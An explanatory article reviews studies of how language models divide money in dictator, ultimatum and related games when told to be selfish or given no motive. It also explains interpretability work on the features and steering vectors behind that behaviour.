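# Language models told to act in their own interest: fairness, alignment training and the simulation of stakeholders

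## What it means for a model to act in its own interest

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Researchers now use these models as stand-ins for people by describing a person and a situation, asking what the person does, and treating the answer as data. When the situation involves money or a conflict, the description often includes a motive, and the simplest motive is self-interest. Models do not always follow it. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, the line "You are a selfish decision maker" and asked it to divide $100 with another player who had no say. The model gave away $22.10 on average.

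That figure is an average over possible answers rather than the amount from a single run. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Zhang and colleagues took the ten most likely pieces, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one and calculated the weighted mean. The word "selfish" did have an effect, since the same calculation gave $46.40 without it, but a player who cared only about money would have given nothing.

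*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) includes a rental negotiation between a model representing the landlord and another representing the tenant. The monthly rent can take eleven values, from $500 to $1,500, and each step up adds a point to the landlord's score and takes one from the tenant's. If both models favor even splits, they will settle near $1,000 however strong a real landlord's bargaining position would be, and a researcher could easily mistake the models' bias for a finding about rents.

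Some of these simulations are meant for policymakers. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) uses survey answers from 1,068 tenants in the Netherlands to build simulated tenants and anticipate how real ones respond to energy-saving renovations. One type of simulated tenant supports renovation in general but worries about a higher rent. If tenants of this type accepted a higher rent too readily in the simulation, a renovation plan would look more popular than it is.

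### Models, prompts and personas

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the words that come next. This stage doesn't teach it how to behave, so if a prompt opens a ransom note, the model will tend to continue it. *Alignment training* comes afterwards. Typically the developers train the model on examples of good answers, then collect judgements about which of two answers people prefer and train the model to give the preferred kind. Some developers replace part of the human judgement with written principles. The result is an *aligned model*, as are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and nearly every chatbot the public uses. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) describe the answers this training favours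 as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, and point out that people in strategic situations often bluff and retaliate.

The *prompt* is the text that the model receives before it answers, and a *persona* is the part of the prompt that assigns it a character, type or role. A persona can be a single line, such as "You only care about your own payoff", which *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) used. *Simulating Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making with Generative Agents in Urban Planning* (2024) used more detailed personas for its eight simulated stakeholders, who include a property developer and an advocate for people on low incomes. Each prompt combines a role and demographic details with an account of daily life or opinions, taken from a survey or interview with a real person in the neighbourhood.

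A *self-interest instruction* is a line that tells the model to be selfish, or to care only about its own payoff. The two wordings are not quite equivalent. If a player who cares only about its own payoff can divide $100 as it likes, the only correct choice is to keep it all. "Selfish" is an everyday word for a sort of person, and selfish people sometimes give money away.

In both cases, the interest comes from the prompt. The $100 is imaginary, and Llama would have no use for real money. Here, a model acts in its own interest if its answers raise the payoff that the prompt attaches to its role. In the rental negotiation, the prompt casts the model as an adviser to the landlord or the tenant, so even the imaginary payoff belongs to someone else. A dictator game cannot settle whether a language model could have interests in some deeper sense.

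### Three games and what self-interest predicts

In the *dictator game*, one player (the dictator) divides a sum and the other must accept the division. A self-interested dictator would give nothing. Because the recipient cannot retaliate or return a favour, *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) treats any gift as non-strategic, a sign of generosity, fairness or concern for the other person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses a somewhat different theory, in which dictators feel discomfort when they depart from the social norm of an equal split. The discomfort is greater for larger departures and for dictators who are more inclined to follow rules in general. This theory applies more easily to language models because it explains giving as rule-following, which doesn't require sympathy for the recipient.

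The *ultimatum game* adds a veto. One player proposes a division, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the responder accepts any positive amount, and the proposer, who can foresee this, offers a dollar or even zero. But Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, reviewed the experiments and found that the vast majority of offers are between 40% and 50% of the sum, almost none are below 20%, and responders often reject low offers.

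A generous ultimatum offer is weak evidence about the proposer's motives, because even a selfish proposer wants to avoid rejection. To fit the experimental results, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of responders accept anything, 30% require at least a quarter of the sum, 30% a third and 10% four ninths. Suppose a proposer with $100 cares only about money and does not know which type of responder he faces. A token offer is accepted by 30% of responders and earns him about $30 on average. An offer of $25 is accepted by 60% and earns $45, while $33.33 is accepted by 90% and earns $60. Everyone accepts $44.44, but he then keeps only $55.56. His best offer is therefore a third, so a model that offers $35 may still be following an instruction to act in its own interest. Fear of rejection cannot explain a generous offer in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

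In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, write the payoffs as T > R > P > S. A player earns T by defecting against a cooperator, R if both cooperate, P if both defect, and S by cooperating with a defector. If these payoffs are $5, $3, $1 and $0, defecting earns $5 instead of $3 against a cooperator, and $1 instead of $0 against a defector. Defecting is better either way, so two self-interested players both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

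That result holds for one simultaneous round. Fehr and Schmidt show that if one player moves first and the other can see the move, even a purely selfish first player has reason to cooperate with someone who will cooperate in return. Repeated rounds can create a similar incentive, so whether cooperation, like an ultimatum offer, is evidence of kindness depends on the rules of the game.

### Fairness as a number

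In these experiments, an observer can measure fairness. A division is fairer when the gap between the two payoffs is smaller, and a player behaves fairly to the extent that it gives up its own payoff to close a gap in its favour. Fehr and Schmidt use the equal split as their reference point because people enter the laboratory as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. Landlords and tenants meet none of those conditions, so an equal split may not be the right standard for judging whether a simulated rent is fair.

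Their formula for the utility, U, of a player who is ahead is:

U = own payoff − b × (own payoff − other's payoff)

The number b measures how much the player minds each dollar of advantage. It runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1. (The full formula has another term for a player who is behind. It explains why responders reject low ultimatum offers, and it never comes into play for a dictator who gives away half or less.)

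If a player has $100 to divide and b = 0.6, keeping everything gives 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40. An even split leaves no gap, so it gives 50, and the player shares. If b = 0, keeping everything gives 100 and an even split still gives 50, so the player keeps everything.

The cases in between follow from a line of algebra. A player who gives away x dollars, up to 50, keeps 100 − x and is ahead by 100 − 2x, so

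U = (100 − x) − b(100 − 2x) = 100(1 − b) + (2b − 1)x

Each dollar the player gives changes their utility by 2b − 1. The player therefore gives until the split is even if b is above 0.5, gives nothing if b is below 0.5, and is indifferent if b is exactly 0.5.

The formula therefore predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, but Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that real people often don't. In one experiment they cite, roughly 20% of people gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. They suggest letting the dislike of each extra dollar of advantage grow as the gap widens, which allows intermediate gifts but makes the formula more complicated.

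The usual human benchmark comes from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games, in which people gave away about 28% of the sum on average. About 64% gave something, which implies that those people gave about 44% on average. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one re-analysis, by Zhang and Ortmann (2014). It upheld Engel's results with one important exception. Engel had found no significant effect of letting dictators take money as well as give it, but the re-analysis did find one, so even the human benchmark depends on which choices people are offered.

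A single average also hides how much people differ. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of people's sensitivity to inequality and found an average b of 0.331. In the dictator game, a person with exactly that value would get a utility of 66.9 from keeping everything and 50 from sharing equally, and so would give nothing. Yet people give 28% on average, according to Engel. Allowing for differences between people narrows the gap. Fehr and Schmidt assign b = 0.6 to 40% of the population, 0.25 to 30% and zero to the rest, which averages 0.315. In that population, 40% would give half and the others nothing, for a mean gift of 20%. This is still below Engel's figure, but much closer to it than the gift of zero predicted from the average b.

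The same caution applies to Llama's average of $22, which is only a little below what people give when nobody has told them to be selfish. That average could come from answers that cluster around $20, or equally from a 44% chance of an even split and a 56% chance of nothing. The mean alone doesn't show whether the model consistently gives little or switches between two rules.

### Where the sharing could come from

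One possible source of a model's social preferences, according to Horton and colleagues, is the vast amount of text in which people discuss how to bargain, what to buy or how to negotiate a job offer. The training data also include much of published social science, quite possibly including the experiments that researchers then run on the model. A model that gives as people do in such an experiment might therefore be repeating what it has read more than showing a general disposition to give.

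Alignment training may also affect whether a model acts in its own interest. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an aligned model from OpenAI, dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that it consistently favoured other people over itself, even when the prompt made the personal stakes high. They suggest that general training toward helpfulness and harmlessness may be responsible, but this is a conjecture. A proper test would compare the same model before and after alignment training.

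The wording of the prompt also affects how much a model gives. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the word "generous" to "selfish", the mean gift fell from $49.10 to $22.10. Subtler wording may matter too, since a request to "divide" money with "another player" arguably suggests sharing before the prompt assigns any persona. These explanations can all be true, because a prompt can only elicit behavior the model learned in training.

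### Playing, predicting and portraying

Studies often mix three tasks that have different standards of success. A model *plays* a game when it chooses whatever serves its assigned payoff. It *predicts* when it states what people would actually do. It *portrays* a character when it answers as that character would, even if the answer harms the character's interests.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish playing a game from predicting how people will play it. A model that always chose the game-theoretic equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, would predict people badly, because people systematically depart from it. To measure prediction, they show the model the history of a game up to a point where a real person had to choose, record the probabilities it assigns to words such as "accept" and "reject", and compare these with what the person did. Portrayal can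 overlap with prediction, as when Xia and colleagues ask the model to answer as one specific resident and then score it against that resident's real survey answer.

Whether Llama did well by giving $22 depends on what task it is judged on. If it was playing the game under a self-interest instruction, giving was a mistake that cost it $22. If it was predicting what the average human dictator gives, which nobody had asked it to do, it was off by only about $6. If it was portraying a selfish person, its accuracy is debatable because people can disagree about what "selfish" means.

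Some prompts ask for more than one of these at once. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) told Llama 3.1 to play a selfless proposer in an ultimatum game and also to maximise its own share of $10. The model's written reasoning went back and forth between the two instructions and settled on $5 each, as the most it could take while still showing some generosity. That offer is hard to score, because a selfless proposer would presumably have given more, a payoff maximiser might well have given less, and many human proposers also choose an even split.

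## How models divide money when no motive is assigned

A model's *default allocation* is the division it chooses when the prompt assigns it no motive. The effect of a self-interest instruction depends on this default. A model that already keeps the whole $100 can't keep more when told to be selfish, but one that gives away half can keep up to $50 more.

### Dictator games

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) collected about 120 dictator-game offers from each of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They worded the game in three ways: the model divides a pot with the user, plays "Player A" and divides it with "Player B", or advises Player A on what to offer. The table gives average offers as a percentage of the pot, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients for games with a small pot and no request for a rationale.

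| Model | Divides with the user | Plays Player A | Advises Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 46 | 45 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16 | 44 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29 | 51 | 6 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49 | 49 | 44 |
| Phi 4 (Microsoft) | 54 | 45 | 52 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36 | 44 | 30 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34 | 47 | 35 |
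| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 51 | 54 | 53 |

Eight of the ten models offer between 44% and 54% when they play Player A, which fits the paper's conclusion that most models favour a nearly even split. When they divide the pot with the user, only four come within five percentage points of half. This fits poorly with one explanation that Cook and colleagues consider, that models trained to satisfy users give whatever answer will please them. Such models should be most generous when the user gets the money, but both versions of Mistral Small and both Phi 4 reasoning models give the user less than they offer as Player A.

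The prompt for the advice column ends with a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible, so the column does not show a pure default. The reminder is close to an instruction to act in Player A's self-interest, and five of the ten models responded with offers of 6% or less.

Gemma 3 gave nothing in any version, but it seems to have taken the payoffs into account. As a control, Cook and colleagues ran a "pie game" in which Player A divides the pot and Player B chooses which part to take. Even a selfish Player A should split the pot evenly here, and Gemma 3 did, to within a few points.

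Other models may have misread the rules. If Player B rejects the offer in this version of the dictator game, Player A keeps the whole pot. Phi 4 nevertheless justified an offer of 40% by pointing out that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, which would matter in an ultimatum game but is irrelevant here.

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as other decisions with the same payoffs. In one, a currency trader chooses what discount to offer a buyer, and can sell at the full market price if the buyer declines. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount, including Scout, which gives almost half in the plain game. Perhaps Scout shares only when the task is recognisably a sharing game. The change of role could also explain the result, because the disguised game is about what a trader should do, and Scout also offered almost nothing as an adviser in the plain game.

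From the undisguised offers, Cook and colleagues estimated b, the dislike of being ahead in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and concluded that nearly every model is more averse to inequality than people are. The size of these estimates is unreliable because the offers cannot determine all three unknowns in the fitted model: b, a similar number a for the dislike of being behind, and the amount of random noise in the choices. As the offered share rises towards half, utility changes at the rate 2b − 1, and beyond half it falls at the rate 1 + 2a. The offers reveal only the size of these two slopes relative to the noise. If the noise and both slopes all double, the fitted model predicts exactly the same offers. The offers can still show whether b is above 0.5, the point above which a player prefers to share. It is above 0.5 for eight of the nine models with estimates, all except Maverick. Gemma 3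 always offered zero, so its b could not be estimated.

### How the system prompt shifts the default

*Benevolent Dictators?* covers eight other models, most of them small or older: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers asked each model to distribute $10 between itself and "a participant", using ten neutral wordings and running each ten times, for up to 100 answers per condition. The paper plots the distributions but doesn't list means. Most models' answers centre on an even split. When these models depart from it, they usually give more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often give away most of the money. Qwen is the exception, keeping the larger share more often than the others.

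The researchers then varied the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They tried an empty one, three very short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four long ones from the commercial chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short ones made little difference except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models markedly more generous and Grok's had a similar effect, while Claude's changed little. The paper lists DeepSeek and Llama among the affected models, but elsewhere it inconsistently describes DeepSeek as stable in all conditions and Llama as not much affected by system prompts. The effect is clearer for Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini.

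Two researchers could measure different defaults for the same model, without either mentioning selfishness or generosity, if one used the bare model and the other used a chatbot product.

### Ultimatum games

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either proposed a division on its own behalf or advised a human proposer, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times, and no prompt stated a goal. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the sum, Gemma 3 offered 23.2%, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 offered 33.1%, Llama 3.3 70B offered 44.1%, Mistral 7B offered 62.3% and Llama 3.2 3B offered 67.9%.

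Araujo and Uhlig describe three modes of behaviour. In "Spock mode" the model keeps nearly everything, which is the game-theoretic strategy against a rational opponent. In "human mode" it offers something near an even split, and in "altruistic mode" it gives away considerably more than half. The same model can show different modes in different situations. With $10 to divide, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% when it played another AI on its own behalf, and about 7% when it advised a human who was playing an AI.

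Spock mode is a poor way to make money from people. Against the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assume, an offer of $7.50 out of $100 would earn about $28 on average, less than half as much as an offer of a third. Araujo and Uhlig assume that people reject anything below 25%, and calculate that a human who followed GPT-5 mini's advice when facing another human would forfeit more than 90% of what they could have earned. A low offer shows that a model has followed the textbook solution, which may not serve its player's interests.

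The over-generous offers are harder to explain. The models' written rationales often cite the risk of rejection, but everyone in Fehr and Schmidt's population accepts 44%, so offering more does not reduce that risk. The offers also don't seem to be based on what the models themselves would accept. When Araujo and Uhlig asked for the lowest share that a responder should accept, Llama 3.3's answer was about 2% of $10 from another AI, but it offered that same opponent 92%.

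Most models' offers depended on whether the responder was a human or an AI, but the direction varied. Averaged over the other conditions, DeepSeek offered 27 percentage points more to humans than to AIs, Llama 3.2 offered 13 more, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral offered about 7 more. Llama 3.3 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 3 offered humans 24 points less. The Becker Friedman Institute's plain-language summary of the study describes greater generosity towards humans as typical, which is true of four of the six models.

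Four models also offered less when advising a human than when playing for themselves. The drop was 72 points for Llama 3.3, 13 for DeepSeek, 10 for GPT-5 mini and 5 for Llama 3.2. These results suggest that some models are more generous with their own imaginary money than with a user's. They are clearer evidence of this than Cook and colleagues' advice condition, because the prompts contain no reminder about maximising points.

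### Do larger sums make models less generous?

According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, models keep a larger share when the sum is larger. *Benevolent Dictators?* reports that they keep a smaller share, and Cook and colleagues found that the size of the sum had no meaningful effect.

| | Cook and colleagues | *Benevolent Dictators?* | Araujo and Uhlig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Dictator | Dictator | Ultimatum |
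| Recipient | The user or "Player B" | "A participant" | A person or an AI |
| Sums | Pots of various sizes | Eight amounts, some with 10 or 20 decimal places | $10, $100, $1,000, $10,000 |
| Runs | About 120 per model | Up to 100 per model and amount | At least 50 per combination |
| Effect of larger sums | None of any importance | Gemini gives more | Four models give less, one gives more, one doesn't change |

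The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the finding of greater generosity concerns Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Araujo and Uhlig did not test. Results also varied among the models they did test. For each tenfold increase in the sum, the average offer fell by 13 points for Llama 3.2, 9 for Llama 3.3 and 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. It rose by 6 for Gemma 3 and stayed the same for GPT-5 mini.

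The veto could explain part of the difference. Someone who would refuse $1 out of $10 might accept $1,000 out of $10,000, so a proposer has a strategic reason to offer a smaller share of a larger sum, while a dictator does not. The minimum shares that DeepSeek and Llama 3.2 would accept did fall as the sum rose, as did their offers. But Gemma 3's minimum fell while its offers rose, and Llama 3.3's rose slightly while its offers fell, so the veto can't fully explain the difference. Cook and colleagues' result is consistent with the veto having an effect, since their game has no effective veto. However, they report the effect per dollar to only three decimal places, which could hide a small slope that adds up over large pots.

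An average effect of stakes can also hide opposite effects. Each tenfold increase in the stakes cut Gemma 3's offer by 15 points when it played another AI on its own behalf, but raised the offer by 29 points when it advised a human playing against an AI.

Gemini may have been reacting to how the numbers looked. *Benevolent Dictators?* uses some very odd amounts, and Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The disagreement therefore most likely comes from the choice of models and, for some of them, also from the veto. Neither team ran Gemini through both games with the same four sums, which would test this directly.

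### What models accept for themselves

In all these games the model decides how much someone else gets. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a share and asked what they thought of it. They took their questions from an earlier experiment in which 150 people each imagined being one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure, each worth between $1 and $50 to them. Some people were asked whether their share was acceptable, and others whether they would swap it for another pirate's. Han and colleagues put the same questions to seven models in the same order and collected about 1,500 answers from each.

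The models accepted shares less often than people did. When the pirate saw only his own share, and that share was neither tiny nor more than half of the treasure, people accepted 80% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in any of the five studies, accepted 33% of these shares, and Gemma 3 accepted 4%. Only a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, at 77%, came close to the human figure.

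In one condition the pirates also knew how much the others valued each share. When a swap would have benefited both sides, people took it less than half the time and every model took it more than 80% of the time. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most of the models never did. Han and colleagues read these swaps as signs of concern for others, though some could be mistakes. Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made more purely selfish swaps than people did.

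This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models share because they care about the other player. It fits better with the rule-following theory of giving, because under a rule of equal shares a dictator would give half and a pirate would refuse less than a quarter.

The form of the question also affects which rule a model applies. Han and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Phi-4. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total or whether another pirate had something better. When asked whether to swap, they mostly reasoned about their own payoff, unless the division already left nobody envious. They did this without being told to be selfish. Adding a sentence that described the model as generous or selfish had less predictable effects,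 raising acceptance of some kinds of division and lowering acceptance of others.

### Egoists and altruists in a simulated city

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) argue in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* that models differ in their basic social character. They placed 225 copies of a model in a city of nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 residents each. A resident's reward rises to a maximum of 1 when the neighbourhood is half full, then falls more gently as it fills up. The total reward is highest with 25 residents in every neighbourhood. But a resident of a neighbourhood that is slightly less than half full can gain by moving to one that is half full, even though this makes the other residents worse off.

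One copy of OpenAI's o1-mini moved to raise its own reward from 0.96 to 0.98, even though it had calculated that the total reward would fall from 210.40 to 208.96. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 accepted a cut in its own reward from 0.98 to 0.96 because the total would rise from 213.36 to 214.76. In the main condition, moves that raised the total without benefiting the mover made up 54% of the classified actions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52% for DeepSeek-R1 and 31% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Such moves made up 0.3% or less for o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B.

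Li and colleagues call Gemini and the DeepSeek models "altruistic optimizers". They call the other three "adaptive egoists", saying that these models became more altruistic once the residents could post on a shared message board. The second label fits badly, because in the main condition o3-mini made no altruistic moves with or without the board, and Qwen made egoistic moves only when it had the board. Some of the percentages may also rest on very few moves. For example, Gemini's results without the board are exactly what 13 moves would produce.

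This is also not quite a default, because the prompt gives each resident the formulas for both its own reward and the collective reward, and asks for reasoning "considering both your personal reward and the system's collective reward". A version without that request produced the same split between models, but it still showed the collective formula. A model that weighs the collective reward might simply be using all the information it was given.

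### How general the lean is

In dictator games, models most often split the money evenly by default, so the 46.4% that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave before it was called selfish is ordinary. Some models don't split evenly, and a model's family is a poor predictor of which ones. Scout and Maverick are both Llama 4 models, but as Player A, one gives almost half and the other almost nothing.

The same model can look generous in one study and selfish in another, so its character is not a reliable guide either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clearest altruist in Li and colleagues' study, but in Han and colleagues' pirate study it made more selfish swaps than people did. The two results are compatible if Gemini's choices favor a higher total regardless of who gets it, or if they follow whichever goals the prompt mentions. In either case, a researcher could not measure Gemini's selfishness once and assume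 the same degree of it in a new simulation.

A model's default split also doesn't show why the model leans that way. An even split could come from the training text, alignment training, the wording of the prompt, or the model mistaking a dictator game for an ultimatum game. Araujo and Uhlig consider alignment training a plausible source of the over-generous offers. But all six of their models had some training after the base stage, and their average offers still ranged from 7.5% to 67.9%.

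## What a selfish instruction changes in a single decision

A single decision is the simplest test of a self-interest instruction, because the player has no reputation to protect and no later round to prepare for. Some models follow the instruction almost perfectly and others keep sharing, but the experiments also use different prompts and answer formats.

### Choosing between two fixed allocations

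Models followed their instructions most closely in the study by Horton and colleagues. The researchers used six dictator games from a 2002 experiment by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which the dictator picks one of two allocations rather than naming an amount. Before each game they gave the model one of three one-line personas: "You only care about your own payoff", "You only care about fairness between players", or a line about caring only for the total payoff. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model played every game 100 times with each persona.

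The example that Horton and colleagues use to explain the games shows what each persona has to compare.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Person A gets | 400 | 700 |
| Person B, the dictator, gets | 600 | 300 |
| Gap between them | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Choosing Left here is no evidence of selfishness. A dictator who cares only about their own payoff picks Left, for 600 instead of 300, but so does one who cares only about fairness, because the gap between the two players' payoffs is smaller. One who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either option. If Right had paid 500 to each player, the fair dictator would have switched to Right and the selfish one would have stayed with Left. Evidence of selfishness has to come from the pattern of choices over several games in which the personas would choose differently.

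The self-interested agents maximised their own payoff, and Horton and colleagues describe the models as following their assigned types almost perfectly. The exceptions they name involve the fairness persona. In one game the more equal allocation is also the spiteful one, and none of the human participants chose it. DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B didn't choose it either, even when prompted to care only about fairness.

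The result means more for GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek than for Llama-3-70B. With no persona, the first three tended to choose the allocation with the higher total, so a selfish choice was a change from their default. Llama-3-70B already looked fairly selfish, so there was less room for the instruction to change its choices. Recall of the original experiment is unlikely to explain these results. Charness and Rabin's paper is almost certainly in the training data of all four models, yet without a persona they chose quite differently from the human participants.

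The task is also very easy. The payoffs are in the prompt and the persona specifies which one matters, so the model only has to compare 600 with 300. Success shows that these models can follow the instruction, but it is little evidence of how they would behave if the selfish choice were harder to identify.

The developers of all four models have since released stronger ones. Horton and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 for the first draft of their paper, later replaced those results, and expect the current ones to become outdated too.

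Another of their experiments suggests that this obedience extends beyond money. They asked GPT-4 to judge a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, choosing one of four answers ranging from "Completely Fair" to "Very Unfair". GPT-4 judged each of four price rises 100 times under each of six political personas, from socialist to libertarian. In about half of the 24 combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers were the same. Real socialists and libertarians would presumably be unanimous less often, so a one-line persona with a short list of answers may produce a caricature as easily as an accurate portrayal.

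### One adjective and an open amount

Zhang and colleagues used a weaker instruction and found a weaker effect. Calling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "selfish" cut its average gift from 46.4% to 22.1%, and calling it "generous" raised it only to 49.1%.

As a generous dictator, Llama could have given away the whole $100, but its average stayed just under an even split. Under these prompts the model behaves as though half were the most a generous person would give, so "selfish" can lower the amount far more than "generous" can raise it.

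The difference doesn't depend on the exact word or sum. Zhang and colleagues tried eight variations, with $20, $70 or $128 to divide, "egoistic" and "prosocial" as the adjectives, and slightly different descriptions of the payment. The generous or prosocial persona gave more in all eight. However, none of the variations told the model to care only about its own payoff, and all asked for an amount without offering a list of options.

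### From the word "selfish" to features in the network

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the place in the network where that one word has its effect. Llama-3.1-8B processes a prompt in 32 layers, one after another. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and passes them on to the next. The researchers recorded the activations at the last piece of the prompt, just before the model answers, under the generous and the selfish prompts. Since the two prompts differ in a single word, the difference in activations must come from that word. For each layer they calculated

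δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

where h is the list of activations.

The individual numbers in δ are hard to interpret, because a network mixes many signals together in the same activations. A *sparse autoencoder* helps to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a weighted sum of directions from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a *feature*, and its weight f measures how active the feature is. The method is called sparse because nearly all the weights are zero for any one text. Many features are active when a text involves a recognisable idea, such as a topic, a mood or a way of dividing things. Zhang and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders from OpenSAE, an open-source toolkit, with about 8.4 million features across the 32 layers.

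To find the relevant features, they scored each one by how far δ points in its direction. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries in δ and the feature's direction. If δ were (3, 4), a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) would score 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and a feature at right angles to it, with direction (0.8, −0.6), would score 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A large positive score means that the feature's direction lines up with the change from "selfish" to "generous", and a large negative score means that it lines up with the change from "generous" to "selfish".

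A feature can score highly for an accidental reason, such as a link with the number 100. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring for the original pair of prompts and all eight variations. In each layer, they shortlisted up to 1,000 active features for every pair and kept only those that made all nine shortlists with the same sign. The 2,048 with the highest average scores became the candidates. They make up 0.024% of all features and are most common in the middle layers, peaking around layer 20.

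### Swapping activations

So far this is only a correlation, because a feature could respond to the word "selfish" without influencing the amount given. To test for influence, Zhang and colleagues used *activation patching*. They kept the generous prompt but replaced the activations of chosen features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. If the model then gives less, those features affect the decision.

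Zhang and colleagues first sorted the candidate features by the kind of task that activates them. They call one group "System 2", after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. These features are more active on arithmetic, logic and multi-step questions. The "System 1" features are more active on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions. The researchers warn that the labels describe only when the features are active and don't imply that the model thinks as people do.

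| Features set to their "selfish" values | Fall in mean giving under the generous prompt |
|---|---|
| 328 System 2 features | 10.3 points |
| 327 System 1 features | 1.0 point |
| A random sample of unclassified candidates, of similar size | 0.6 points |

The gap between the generous and selfish prompts is 27 points, so the 328 System 2 features alone account for well over a third of it. Patching both groups together had nearly the same effect as patching all 2,048 candidates. Patching also worked in reverse, since values from the generous prompt raised the amount the model gave under the selfish prompt.

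To see what the features might represent, the researchers checked which words each one makes more likely in the model's output. Some promote "split", "equal" or "50", and others promote "zero" or "minimal". Of the features that matched their word lists for strategy, 67.4% counted as self-interested and 32.6% as fair. The self-interested list is loose, with words like "poor", "small" and "unable", so the two-to-one ratio is weak evidence.

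The patching results are more informative than the labels. Changing the strategy features substantially altered the amount the model gave, while changing features linked to emotional words made little difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that negative emotional features are far more common than positive ones, and suggest that the model's giving may resemble an attempt to avoid guilt. The patching results count against this, because if it were true, changing the features for guilt and sadness should have affected the amount.

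### Steering other games

Patching needs a second prompt to copy from. Zhang and colleagues built a more general tool by combining the differences in the 655 System 1 and System 2 features into a single *steering vector*, **f**, for each layer. While the model answers a neutral prompt, they add a multiple of it to the activations:

h′ = h + α**f**

In the dictator game, pushing the model in the generous direction (positive α) moved its answers toward an even split, and pushing it in the selfish direction (negative α) moved them toward zero. The prompt was the same throughout and didn't mention generosity or selfishness.

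The researchers then applied the same vector to games they had not used to construct it. In the *trust game*, an investor with $100 decides how much to send to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it. Llama invested 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. In the *public goods game*, four players each have $20 and can contribute to a common account that pays every player half of the total contributed. Each dollar contributed costs the contributor a net 50 cents and gives each of the other three players 50 cents. Positive steering raised contributions and negative steering lowered them.

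The best clue to what the vector does comes from the ultimatum game, where the results suggest a stronger preference for equal shares rather than generosity. Positive steering raised both the offers that Llama made as a proposer and the smallest offer it would accept as a responder. A player who insists on equality would do both, but a more generous responder should accept less. Negative steering lowered both amounts, as expected of a player who cares only about money.

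Another possible explanation is that the vector simply makes the model favour larger numbers, which would be enough to pass all of the transfer tests. These prompts all call for an amount to give, contribute, invest or demand, and the larger amount is always the generous or fair answer. None calls for the amount the model would keep. Some of the features do act on numbers, and the influential System 2 group consists of features that are relatively active in tasks such as arithmetic.

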